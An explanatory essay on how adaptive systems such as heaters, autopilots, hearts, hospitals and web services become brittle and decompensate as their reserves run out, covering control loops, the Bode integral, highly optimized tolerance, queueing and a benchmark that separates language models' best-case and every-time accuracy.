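# Brittleness and Decompensation: How Adaptive Systems Fail Under Load, and What This Means for Automation

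## Adaptive systems, disturbances and reserves

An adaptive system is a machine, organism, team or organisation that changes its behaviour to keep meeting its goals when conditions change. The human body, for example, holds its temperature and blood pressure nearly steady through exercise, heat and moderate blood loss. Aircraft on autopilot, power grids, hospitals and busy websites are also adaptive systems. A disturbance is anything that pushes such a system away from where it should be, such as ice on a wing or a surge of patients. Every adaptive system has a limited capacity to respond to disturbances. While that capacity lasts, a system under growing strain can look much like one at rest. When the capacity runs out, performance may fall very quickly, a property that researchers call brittleness. The study of these failures draws on control engineering, medicine and research into how people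 work with automation. It aims to design systems, and the jobs of the people who supervise them, so that trouble becomes visible while there is still capacity to deal with it.

### The control loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering, where the basic unit is the control loop. A loop has a goal, a measurement, a correction and, in any physical system, a limit on the correction. For example, a room thermostat set to 20 °C measures the air with a sensor and turns on a heater when the air is colder than the setting. Engineers call the heater an actuator, the part that turns the controller's signal into a physical effect. According to *Appendix A. Glossary*, a control-engineering glossary published by O'Reilly, the signal can be arbitrarily large but the heater's output cannot. The kind of correction is also limited, because the heater cannot cool the room during a heatwave.

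Suppose a house loses 0.25 kilowatts of heat for every degree Celsius that the inside is warmer than the outside, and its heater delivers at most 5 kilowatts. When it is 10 °C outside, keeping the house at 20 °C takes 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 kilowatts, so the heater runs half the time. At 0 °C outside, it takes 5 kilowatts, and the heater never switches off. At −4 °C, it would take 6 kilowatts, so the house cools until the heat loss falls to 5 kilowatts, which happens when the inside reaches 16 °C.

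The load is the total demand that current tasks and disturbances place on the system, which here is the heat the house needs. The heater's work is compensation, a response that cancels the effect of a disturbance without removing its cause, in this case the weather. The reserve, which David Woods calls the capacity for manoeuvre, is the part of the capacity to respond that is still unused. It is 2.5 kilowatts when the outside temperature is 10 °C and zero when it is 0 °C, but the room thermometer reads 20 °C in both cases. Anyone who wants to know how much heating is left has to look at how hard the heater is working, because the room temperature reveals this too late to be of much use.

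Better controllers make this worse. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, describes a common design that adds up several kinds of correction. One is proportional to the present error, and on its own it does not bring the error to zero. In the same house, a heater that gave one kilowatt per degree of error would let the room fall to 18 °C with 10 °C outside and to 16 °C with 0 °C outside, so the drop in temperature would roughly indicate the load. Another kind, integral action, keeps adding correction for as long as any error remains, which removes the steady error and, with it, this indication of the load. FBSwiki also lists other drawbacks of feedback. A badly designed loop can become unstable, and feedback can pass sensor noise into the system. It also ties parts together so that the behaviour of one depends on another.

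### Layers and supervisors

Real systems usually have layered control loops. A lower loop makes the corrections, and a supervisor above it monitors the result, sets the goal and intervenes when the lower loop's corrections are not enough.

The supervisor can be a machine. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a group of computers. Its documentation page *Controllers* explains the design using the same thermostat. Each controller compares the current state with a desired state and acts to close the gap. Another page, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, describes a higher loop that responds to changes in demand. By default, it checks every 15 seconds how heavily a program's running copies use their resources, compares the figure with a target, and adjusts the desired number of copies. Other controllers then start or stop copies, so the output of the upper loop is the goal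 of the lower one. The documentation accepts that the system may never reach a stable state, and treats this as harmless as long as the controllers are running and able to make useful changes. That ability depends on reserves. If no computer in the group has room for another copy, the upper loop can keep raising the desired number, but no new copies will start.

When the supervisor is a person, engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. An autopilot, for example, continuously moves the aircraft's control surfaces while the pilot chooses the heading and altitude and monitors the flight. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the term, divided the supervisor's work into six functions in a text published by HFES, the professional society for human factors research: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning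 from experience. But Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that operators could end up with an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks and little support for them. They have to check that the automation is working and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over themselves. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and a separate diagnostic skill to find out what went wrong.

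### From hearts to hospital wards

Researchers apply these words to a heart, an autopilot, a computer service and a hospital ward, and the words may not mean the same thing each time.

For the heart they do, more or less literally. Li, Cruz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust efficiency and actuator saturation explain healthy heart rate control and variability*, studied five healthy young athletes on stationary bicycles. In their account the work rate is the disturbance. Heart rate, breathing and the widening of blood vessels are the actuators, and the errors to keep small are in quantities such as blood flow to the brain and oxygen in the arteries. The athletes rode at three levels of effort, and at each level the work rate jumped up and down by the same 50 watts. In a typical rider each extra watt raised the heart rate by 0.44 beats per minute at the lowest level, by 0.14 at the middle level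 and by 0.04 at the highest. So a step that drew 22 extra beats a minute from a lightly loaded heart drew 7, and then about 2. (The last figure is rough, because at the highest level the heart rate never settled.)

Li and colleagues attribute the shrinking response largely to the limits of a different actuator, the blood vessels of the brain. These vessels keep the brain's blood flow nearly constant while mean arterial pressure stays between about 50 and 150 millimetres of mercury. Above that range they can no longer compensate, and the brain risks swelling or bleeding, so heart rate cannot keep rising as steeply with each extra watt. To test this explanation, the researchers used a standard method from control engineering, which picks the heart rate that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations in blood pressure, oxygen extraction and heart rate. When they raised the weights on pressure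 and heart rate at higher workloads, the model reproduced the flattening. They chose the weights to suit each rider and simulated blood pressure instead of measuring it, so the fit is good support for the explanation but not proof of it. They compare the heart to a self-driving car on ice, which is less able to manoeuvre because its brakes and steering reach their limits. The car, the heart, the autopilot and the autoscaler share a mechanism. Each has a measured quantity, a correction and a limit on that correction, and the same mathematics describes them all.

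A hospital fits this description less closely. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a large American hospital in which an operation was nearly over when staff learned that the recovery room was full and could not take the patient. One of the recovery room's places held a patient who should have gone straight to intensive care. The intensive care bed held someone well enough for an ordinary ward, and the ward bed held a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The operating theatre therefore depended on when the relative arrived. The units of a hospital are normally loosely coupled, meaning that trouble in one has little effect on the others, because each has some slack to absorb it. This hospital had no slack for about five weeks.

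"Going solid" is slang from nuclear power. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but once water fills it completely, there is no compressible steam left as a cushion, and its behaviour changes abruptly and becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen call the hospital's problems "similar in many respects" to the boiler's, which is about right. A hospital can run out of free beds, and delays then spread from unit to unit. But no single controller runs a hospital, and the people in it have goals of their own. Cook and Rasmussen report that staff under this kind of pressure overstate how sick their patients are to get more nurses, say that a free bed is still being cleaned, or keep a patient in intensive care to hold the bed for a planned operation. As a hospital's reserve shrinks, measurements of it become less reliable, and the hoarding helps keep the hospital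 full. Boilers have no equivalent of this behaviour, so a remedy borrowed from them would not address it.

### Where the ideas came from

The term "decompensation" comes from medicine. Cardiologists call heart failure compensated while the body keeps circulation adequate through adjustments such as a faster pulse and fluid retention, and decompensated when those adjustments are no longer enough.

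The idea entered the study of human error through anaesthesia. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) retells an incident from a collection that the anaesthetist Richard Cook and others assembled in 1991. An elderly patient with a failing heart needed surgery for a blood clot in the arm and had a blood pressure of 210 over 120. The anaesthetist on the case gave two drugs in turn to lower it, and within ten minutes the upper figure fell from about 200 to 90. This was much further than intended, probably because the patient had too little fluid in the blood vessels. An earlier diuretic and very high blood sugar had caused fluid loss by increasing the urine output. The anaesthetist seems to have believed that the fluid volume was high. The shortage was not apparent from the blood pressure, but the urine output and blood sugar were warning signs. The patient survived, but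 tests showed a heart attack during the emergency treatment or the operation. The colleagues who worked this out knew how the case had ended, and the effect of such knowledge on judgement is one of the book's main subjects.

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and Woods put pilots through unusual situations in flight simulators. The pilots could operate the automation well enough on typical flights, but in the unusual situations they showed gaps in their understanding of what it was doing and what it would do next. They had been unaware of many of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards, according to Woods and colleagues.

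These strands came together in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working when events go beyond their plans. The field took shape at a symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. In the book that followed, Woods and Cook (2006) argued that disruptions show where a system's limits lie and how it behaves near them, so incidents are worth studying even when nobody is hurt. They also described decompensation as a general pattern, in which automatic responses hold off a growing disturbance until they no longer can. Woods and Matthieu Branlat (2011) drew on cases in urban firefighting and crisis management to expand this account to three basic patterns of failure. In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount. When people or units work at cross-purposes, each acts sensibly for its own part of the job, but the system as a whole suffers.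 A system stuck in outdated behaviours keeps relying on what worked before conditions changed. In a seminar given in Norway, Woods (2025) raised the same concerns about networks of human and software agents, citing a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in which automation sometimes interfered with the crew's work.

### Pessimists and optimists

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. Extended to adaptive systems, this pessimistic view is that they expand until they have no reserve, then saturate and collapse, and that managers can do little to prevent it.

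Cook and Rasmussen give this view a mechanism, although they are not fatalists. They quote Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", under which every system operates at its capacity because people soon use any improvement to do more work. They picture an organisation as a point moving within three boundaries: economic failure, overwork and accident. Pressures to save money and effort both push the point towards the accident boundary. The organisation keeps a safety margin short of that boundary, but when it crosses the margin and nothing bad happens, the margin tends to shift towards the accident boundary.

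The optimists answer that some organisations work near dangerous limits for years and rarely cross them. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations, and Cook and Rasmussen offer American commercial aviation and nuclear power as examples. Such organisations keep their margins stable and change their operations in small steps, and their people share an accurate idea of how close they are to the limits. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* adds that they stay curious about why they are succeeding, invite doubt and minority opinion, and do not treat past results as a guarantee. The chapter presents resilience engineering as the practical agenda that follows, in which organisations monitor and manage their own capacity to adapt. However, it describes what these organisations do "ideally", which is weak evidence against Perrow.

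The disagreement is largely about whether an organisation can tell how close it is to the accident boundary before crossing it. Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents reveal the boundary's position unambiguously, and in 2005 they found little or no work on locating an organisation's operating point or on damping its movements. They also observe that high-reliability organisations are usually under close outside regulation. This makes the optimists' best examples harder to interpret, since the reserves in aviation may survive partly because a regulator stops airlines from using them up. A hospital that wanted the same protection would need someone to require and pay for beds that are empty on most days, even though a full hospital may well be in better financial shape.

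## Brittleness: performance that falls suddenly at a limit

A hospital that keeps every bed full may treat more patients than its neighbour for years, then do far worse on the day of a train crash. Researchers broadly agree that brittleness means this kind of sudden fall in performance, but they define it differently, so a system can be brittle under one definition and not under another.

### Three definitions

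In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods describes brittleness as a rapid decline or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. This description is much easier to apply after a system has failed than before, because until then nobody has seen how its performance falls.

Woods therefore adds an operational definition for people who have to measure and act on brittleness. A system is brittle if it has too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. A system is saturated when current demands use up all of its capacity to respond, and graceful extensibility is the ability to find further capacity when surprises push the system to its limits. To judge the risk, Woods compares the remaining capacity for manoeuvre with what present and upcoming demands will need. By this standard, a full hospital that cannot borrow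 beds or staff is brittle today, even if the train never crashes. Applying the definition requires somebody to estimate the upcoming demands, including surprises, and Woods gives no scale for how much extensibility is too little.

In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh took their definition of brittleness from materials science. Glass is hard but shatters, while copper is softer and stretches a long way before it breaks. They define a system's hardness as its performance within its specified tolerance, and its ductility as its performance outside that tolerance. Brittleness is hardness divided by ductility, with both measured as areas under a performance curve. This makes brittleness measurable, but the measure can give odd results. If an engineer improves a system's performance within tolerance and changes nothing else, the system becomes more brittle by this measure.

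Suppose a website answers 98 per cent of requests on time up to its limit, drops at once to 60 per cent beyond it, and can rent extra computers within a minute. It is brittle by the descriptive definition, because the drop is sudden. The ratio of 98 to 60 is low, at about 1.6. By the operational definition the website is probably not brittle, because it can add capacity when it needs to.

### How a brittle system can have the better average

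Suppose two online services each have a design limit of 100 requests per second. The table shows the share of requests each answers on time.

| Requests per second | Brittle service | Gradual service |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98% | 88% |
| 100 | 98% | 84% |
| 110 | 40% | 76% |
| 120 | 5% | 68% |
| 140 | 0% | 52% |

If the load is 120 on ten days a year and 80 on all the others, the brittle service averages about 95 per cent over the year and the gradual one about 87 per cent. The gradual service averages better only if more than 50 days a year are overloaded. A manager who compares yearly averages will choose the brittle service, and in most years nobody will complain about the choice.

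Bush and colleagues allow for this with a formula that multiplies performance inside and outside the tolerance by how likely those conditions are and how much users value performance in them, then adds the two results. For an emergency telephone line, an answer during a disaster might be worth ten times an answer on a quiet day. With that weighting, the service that degrades gradually is the better choice if there are six or more overloaded days a year. So average performance is a poor guide wherever people need the system most when it is under the greatest strain.

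The table also shows that the ratio depends heavily on which load past the limit is chosen. With one load on each side of the limit, the brittle service scores 98/40, or about 2.5, if the higher load is 110 requests per second, and 98/5, or about 20, if it is 120. Using areas instead does not remove this problem, because someone still has to decide how far past the limit to measure.

The gradual service might do worse on ordinary days because it keeps some capacity in reserve. Bush and colleagues give the example of a communications network that reserves some bandwidth, so it can support fewer users but cuts off fewer calls in progress. In their simulation of a two-part chain, performance was best with the more brittle part at the end, where its failures could affect fewer other parts. But for data networks that are going to fail anyway, they recommend that an early component fail first,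 because a packet lost close to its destination wastes the work of carrying it that far.

### Unreliability, lack of robustness and slow recovery

Engineers already measure several kinds of weakness that people confuse with brittleness, including unreliability. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a given time under stated conditions. A service that loses one request in twenty at random, whatever the load, is unreliable but not brittle. The brittle service in the table could have an excellent reliability record, provided that the stated conditions stop at 100 requests per second. Paglioni and colleagues warn that a system tuned for normal operation can be highly reliable but unprepared for events that nobody modelled. They also note that a system that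 can reroute work around a fault usually has more interacting parts, which can make it less reliable.

Woods contrasts graceful extensibility with robustness, meaning the ability to absorb a wider range of disruptions. If the owner of the brittle service doubles its number of computers, the load at which performance drops might rise from 100 to 200 requests per second. The service is then more robust, and the extra computers may be worth the money, but performance falls just as steeply when the load passes 200.

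Brittleness is separate from recovery, which happens after performance falls. Paglioni and colleagues explain that engineers have traditionally measured resilience by how quickly a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Ecologists, following Holling in 1973, allow for several stable states and ask how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it moves from one to another. A service that collapses at 110 requests per second and is back to normal a minute after the load drops is brittle but recovers quickly. Another might degrade gradually but take a week to repair.

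### Whether optimisation breeds brittleness

Resilience researchers often argue that brittleness is a by-product of optimisation. They reason that every system has limited money, staff, material or computing power, so whatever its designers devote to the disturbances they expect is unavailable for others. When conditions change, the system faces some disturbances to which the designers gave little weight, and it is less protected against them than if the designers had spread the same resources evenly.

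Woods holds that every system has finite resources and faces changing conditions, which is hard to dispute. The premise that tuning a system for some conditions leaves it less prepared for others is more debatable. A hospital that replaces a slow laboratory test with a fast one becomes better prepared for nearly everything. The trade-off applies only once a system has run out of such improvements, and Woods does not establish that real organisations have.

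In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle built a simple model in which the trade-off does appear. The model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is either empty or has a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if that square has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. Sparks are much more likely in one corner than elsewhere. A computer procedure plants trees one at a time, always on the square that adds most to the expected yield.

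The result is a dense forest of compact patches separated by firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9. Random planting does much worse, because beyond a certain density the trees join into one mass that a single spark can burn. In the optimised forest, the firebreaks are closer together where sparks are more common. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) showed in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that the best patch size in a two-dimensional forest is proportional to the probability of a spark raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the best patch is therefore a hundred times larger. This design is sensible while the forecast of sparks holds, but if sparks become equally common everywhere, a fire where they were expected to be rarest burns a hundred times as much as one where they were expected to be most common. The optimised forest is also sensitive to mistakes,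 since one stray tree in a firebreak can let the fire through.

Such systems are called "robust yet fragile" because they are robust to the disturbances they were built for and fragile to others. Carlson and Doyle give the physical example of a straight, smooth water pipe. Water can flow through it in orderly layers up to a Reynolds number (a measure that rises with the speed of the flow) of about 100,000, whereas in a rough or twisting pipe the flow becomes turbulent below 1,000. At the same pressure, the smooth pipe carries far more water, but a little roughness or vibration can upset the flow. Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in computer networks, which cope with the loss of a router but can be extremely sensitive to a software bug.

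Doyle and Marie Csete extended the comparison to biology in a 2002 paper. According to *The natural defense system and the normative self model*, they found that aircraft and living things share networks, emergent properties and robustness. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) used random sampling to test how sensitive three models of the cell cycle were to changes in their parameters. The fragile mechanisms they identified included targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. This is some evidence that fragility in cells is concentrated in particular places, though it comes from models.

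Carlson and Doyle stress that their model forest does not represent any specific system, and the data support this. In the solution by Newman and colleagues, fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, compared with only about three times as rare in real forests.

Newman and colleagues' more basic objection is to maximising the average, which they argue would cause the trouble even if the forecast were perfect and every firebreak sound. In an average, losing 90 per cent of the forest counts as 1.8 times as bad as losing half. A risk-averse forester would consider it far worse, and under one of the formulas they tried, it is about 140 times as bad. Optimising with this formula makes the largest patches smaller and removes the possibility of losing everything. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, it reduced the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900. A still more cautious formula reduced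 it to 0.888.

This is a strong argument against the view that efficiency and brittleness are inseparable, because the model forest keeps nearly all its efficiency when the designer gives disasters their proper weight. But Newman and colleagues only conjecture that a forest designed this way would also do better with faulty firebreaks and changed spark patterns, and they note that caution could reduce efficiency more in other models. Carlson and Doyle themselves mention that engineers often accept less than the peak yield to gain a margin. The defensible version of the argument is that brittleness comes from maximising an average against a fixed forecast, which fairly describes how many organisations set their budgets.

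### The Bode integral

In one area of engineering, the trade-off is a theorem. Any disturbance to a control loop is a mixture of slow and fast variations, and feedback does not treat them all alike. Engineers write |S| for the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency. Where |S| is 0.5 the loop halves the disturbance, and where |S| is 2 the loop doubles it. Hendrik Bode showed that for certain loops

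∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0,

where ω is the frequency in radians per second. The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel exactly. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface somewhere else.

Suppose a loop halves every disturbance between 0 and 10 radians per second. This contributes 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9, to the integral. The loop can balance this by doubling disturbances over the next 10 radians per second, or by amplifying them by a factor of about 1.19 over the next 40. Cutting the slow disturbances to a tenth instead raises the amount to balance to about 23, and the amplification over those 40 radians per second to about 1.78. In principle, a designer could make the amplification unnoticeable by spreading it over an endless range of frequencies. But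 Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) explain in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* that this takes more bandwidth than real hardware usually has.

The theorem requires that the loop be linear, that its components be stable before the loop is closed, and that its relative degree be at least two, which means that its response to very fast signals falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through a loop with a relative degree of one, where the integral is −π/2, so the loop suppresses more than it amplifies. If the uncontrolled system is unstable, the integral is positive, and the loop has to amplify more than it suppresses.

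The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was an example. At its design point, a small pitch error would double about every 0.12 seconds if nothing corrected it. The control engineer Gunter Stein later estimated from the integral that the control system would have to amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.7. The factor could be no more than about 1.3 to guarantee the usual 45-degree phase margin, a standard measure of how far a loop is from instability. According to Stein, the design teams had argued for years about who was at fault, when the specification was nearly unattainable.

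Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity*, repeated the analysis at NASA with more detailed models. The integral held to every decimal place printed. Stein's estimate was less reliable because it depends on the range of frequencies over which the controller can act, which Grauer found to depend on the control software as well as the aircraft. For the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, the simple method was too imprecise to set design limits, but conventional analysis showed that the aircraft's margins were acceptable. Even in flight control, the theorem is more useful for explaining why a specification is hard to meet than for predicting what a given aircraft can achieve.

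The waterbed effect differs from brittleness but can lead to it by bringing a loop closer to instability. In a linear loop, doubling the disturbance doubles the error, with no sudden drop in performance. However, the reciprocal of the largest value of |S| measures how far the loop is from instability, so a designer who suppresses slow disturbances very strongly may leave little distance. A modest change in the aircraft, such as an extra delay in its actuators, can then make the loop unstable, and the aircraft can quickly go out of control.

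### From control loops to organisations

The mathematics carries over to a person doing a continuous physical task. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) applies a related integral, for a different response function, to someone balancing a stick. The model's amplification peaks between one and two cycles per second, where experimenters have seen the stick wobble.

Nobody has measured an |S| for a hospital, and a hospital does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its response is not linear, because the fortieth patient in an hour causes far more trouble than the fourth. Its response is not fixed either, because staff change their procedures during a crisis and call in people from outside. An improvement in one place need not cause a loss in another, as the faster laboratory test shows. A hospital that schedules operations to keep its beds evenly full all week may well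 have less room for a winter flu epidemic, but its limited number of beds would explain that without Bode's integral.

Other formal results have similar restrictions. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, show that large networks with linear dynamics cannot be both as robust as possible to changes in their connections and as efficient as possible at responding to signals. Woods (2013), in *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs*, makes a much broader claim, that a few basic trade-offs set hard limits for adaptive systems of any type, but acknowledges that complexity theorists were still looking for a formal account that would unify these trade-offs. For organisations, the optimality–brittleness trade-off is therefore a heuristic. It gives managers a good reason to ask which disturbances a new efficiency measure will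 make harder to handle, but it does not prove that there must be any.

### Ceilings and floors in language models

An average score can hide an AI model's weak spots, just as a yearly average hides the brittle service's bad days. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built to expose them. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 316 of the questions include an image. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts.

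Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try, and reached 100 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to be right every time, they passed only 85.8 per cent of question families on average. The gap was much larger for weaker models. Among twelve representative models, scores were at least 98.5 per cent when one success was enough, but ranged from 92.4 down to 18.6 per cent when every attempt had to be right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks measure a model's ceiling (what it can do at its best) and hide its floor (what it does every time).

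*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) draws the same distinction for factual and mathematical questions. It defines the reliability gap as the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording minus the share it gets right in all of them. Most of the models it tested were small or old by late 2026, so the newer results are the better guide to current systems.

The best models' mistakes seem to cluster on particular questions. If a model had an independent 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, it would get eight in a row right 78 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time. The top five models got whole families of questions right more often than either figure. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The gap is probably narrower on everyday questions,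 because the selection method favoured questions that models get right only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

The strict score does not distinguish brittleness from unreliability, because it counts both as failures. A model that gives different answers to an identical question is unreliable. One that handles three variants every time and always fails the fourth is closer to brittle, because a small change in the question causes a large fall in performance. The score also does not measure the effect of load, since each task is a single exchange and Kelly and colleagues exclude the stability of the computers that run the model. To draw a curve like those of the two online services, a tester would have to raise the demand in steps, such as from 5 mugs in the picture to 50 or from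 one task at a time to a hundred, and record whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly.

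## Saturation: how the capacity to respond is used up

A system is saturated when it has no capacity for manoeuvre left. How close it is to that point largely determines whether its performance declines gradually or drops suddenly as demand rises. An engineer can calculate a machine's remaining capacity, but that of a hospital or fire brigade is harder to measure, partly because people find ways to keep working after the official capacity has run out.

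### Remaining capacity in a machine

For an actuator, the remaining capacity is

c = 1 − |u| / u_max,

where u is the actuator's present output and u_max is the most it can deliver. The vertical bars mean that direction does not matter, so a rudder turned fully left is as saturated as one turned fully right. The 5-kilowatt house heater has to supply 3.75 kilowatts when it is 5 °C outside, so c is 0.25.

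*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) applies the formula to aircraft. In its model, a fault such as damage to a control surface makes an actuator less effective, so the autopilot has to use more of the actuator's range to get the same result. Suppose a control surface is using 40 per cent of its range when damage halves its effect. The autopilot doubles the deflection to 80 per cent, and c drops from 0.6 to 0.2 while the aircraft holds its course.

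Of an aircraft's several actuators, Eraslan and colleagues count only the one closest to its limit. They then take the root mean square, a kind of average, over the time since the fault. This is reasonable for comparing designs afterwards, but it would make a poor warning. If c is 0.6 for nine minutes and zero for one, the average is 0.57, and nobody could tell from it that an actuator had spent a minute at its limit.

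The formula also leaves out how far demand exceeds capacity and how fast the system can respond. For the heater, c is zero when it is 0 °C outside and the heater can just cope, but it is also zero at −20 °C, when the house needs twice what the heater can supply. Many actuators have a limit on how fast they can move as well as how far, according to the University of Illinois' *Lecture 10B*, so an actuator with plenty of range left may still respond too late.

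A controller can hold back some of its range. Eraslan and colleagues set a threshold below the limit, beyond which the controller passes on only a fraction of further corrections. With a threshold of 4 kilowatts and a fraction of one half, a heater that would otherwise go to 4.6 kilowatts goes to 4.3. A supervisor can also relax the goal. When it is 0 °C outside, turning the thermostat down from 20 to 18 °C reduces the heat needed from 5 to 4.5 kilowatts and brings c back up to 0.1. The room is cooler, but the heater can respond again if it gets slightly colder outside.

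### Wind-up

Saturation can keep causing problems after the load has dropped, because integral action keeps adding correction even when the actuator is at its limit. Engineers call this integrator wind-up.

Suppose the heater's controller raises its command by 0.5 kilowatts for every hour that the room is one degree too cold. On a night at −4 °C, the heater runs at its full 5 kilowatts and the room settles at 16 °C, four degrees below its 20 °C target. After eight hours, the command has risen by 0.5 × 4 × 8 = 16 kilowatts, to 21, though the heater still delivers 5. By morning it is 10 °C outside, and 2.5 kilowatts would be enough. But the command starts to fall only once the room is warmer than 20 °C, and it must fall by at least 16 kilowatts before the heater begins to turn down. That takes 32 degree-hours of overheating, such as eight hours at four degrees too warm. In the same way, a badly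 designed cruise control can make a car exceed its set speed after a hill that was too steep for the engine.

The usual remedy, anti-windup, compares the command with what the actuator delivers and stops the sum from growing when the two differ. This prevents the overshoot, but as the University of Illinois lecture points out, it does not remove the physical limit, so the house would be just as cold during the night.

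### Queues

The heater's accumulated error is only a number in a controller's memory, and a programmer can arrange to reset it, but a backlog of waiting people or tasks is work that somebody has to do.

Queueing theory calls whoever or whatever does the work a server. For a single server and tasks that arrive at random, the mean time a task spends in the system, including the wait, is

T = S / (1 − ρ),

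where S is the mean time the task itself takes and ρ is the utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. The formula follows from two observations. A new task finds N others there on average, each needing S minutes, and then needs S minutes itself, so T = S(N + 1). Over a long period, N also equals the arrival rate multiplied by T, and the arrival rate multiplied by S is ρ. Therefore T = S + ρT, which rearranges to the formula.

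The table gives the mean time for a one-minute task, at a single server and at ten servers that share one queue.

| Utilisation | One server | Ten servers, one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| 80% | 5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

A busy server is very sensitive to forecasting errors. If a manager plans for 50 per cent utilisation and 10 per cent more work arrives than expected, the single server's mean time rises from 2 minutes to 2.2. If the manager plans for 90 per cent, the same error raises it from 10 minutes to 100. With the 90 per cent plan, 12 per cent more work than expected exceeds the server's capacity, and the queue grows for as long as the load lasts.

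These figures assume that tasks arrive independently, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), and that everyone waits as long as it takes. The load must also stay constant long enough for the averages to settle. With tasks averaging one minute, that takes several hours at 90 per cent and about a month at 99 per cent, so a rush lasting an hour would not produce the 100-minute figure. If every task takes exactly one minute, the mean time at 90 per cent is 5.5 minutes instead of 10. If tasks also arrive at regular intervals, nobody waits, even at 99 per cent. High utilisation therefore causes delay only when arrivals or task lengths vary.

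Pooling helps because no server stands idle while a task waits in another server's queue. But it also gives less warning of saturation. Between 50 and 90 per cent utilisation, the time at the single server rises by eight minutes, which is easy to notice, while the pooled time rises by about 40 seconds. The pooled time then increases more than sixfold between 90 and 99 per cent.

For the same reason, large hospitals can run fuller than small ones. If patient numbers vary at random, a 20-bed unit with an average of 17 patients will have more patients than beds about one day in five. A 200-bed hospital with an average of 170 patients is just as full, but will have too few beds only about one day in ninety. University of Basel researchers who studied 102 Swiss hospitals found that the smaller ones reach their capacity limit much earlier, according to Medical Xpress' *Excessive bed occupancy in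 hospitals leads to rising mortality, finds analysis* (2023). The advantage of size disappears when the variation is not random. For example, a flu epidemic can fill every ward in a region in the same week, leaving no spare beds to share.

### Intensive care units that are always full

Richard Cook's *Being Bumpable* (2006) is a study of intensive care units that were continuously full. MacKinnon, Barnaby and colleagues summarise its central incident in *Adding Resilience to Hospital Bed Allocation, using FRAM* (2023). A patient needed an intensive care bed after surgery, but the operation ended before one was free. The patient spent a few hours in a recovery room and then moved to intensive care. Arranging this took many telephone calls, some arguments and several changes of plan.

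Staff call a patient "bumpable" if the patient is well enough to move out when someone sicker needs the bed. Suppose two units each have twelve beds and twelve patients, and three of the patients in one unit are bumpable. Both units report 100 per cent occupancy, but only the one with bumpable patients has any capacity for manoeuvre. This reserve depends on the staff's knowledge of their patients and doesn't show up in a count of beds. Using it carries a risk, because some patients who leave early get worse and come back, which staff call a "bounceback".

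In a commentary on the study, Woods and Hollnagel explain that outsiders easily miss such arrangements because they become so routine that even the staff hardly notice them and have trouble describing them. Researchers therefore learn most by watching what people do when beds, time or attention have nearly run out.

Bumping works only if the patient has somewhere to go. In the hospital that had "gone solid", every unit was full, so a patient waiting for a ride home could hold up an operation. Cook and Rasmussen also describe surgeons cancelling an operation after the patient was already under anaesthetic. Staff had come to routinely start operations in the expectation that a bed would become free, but this time the patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse.

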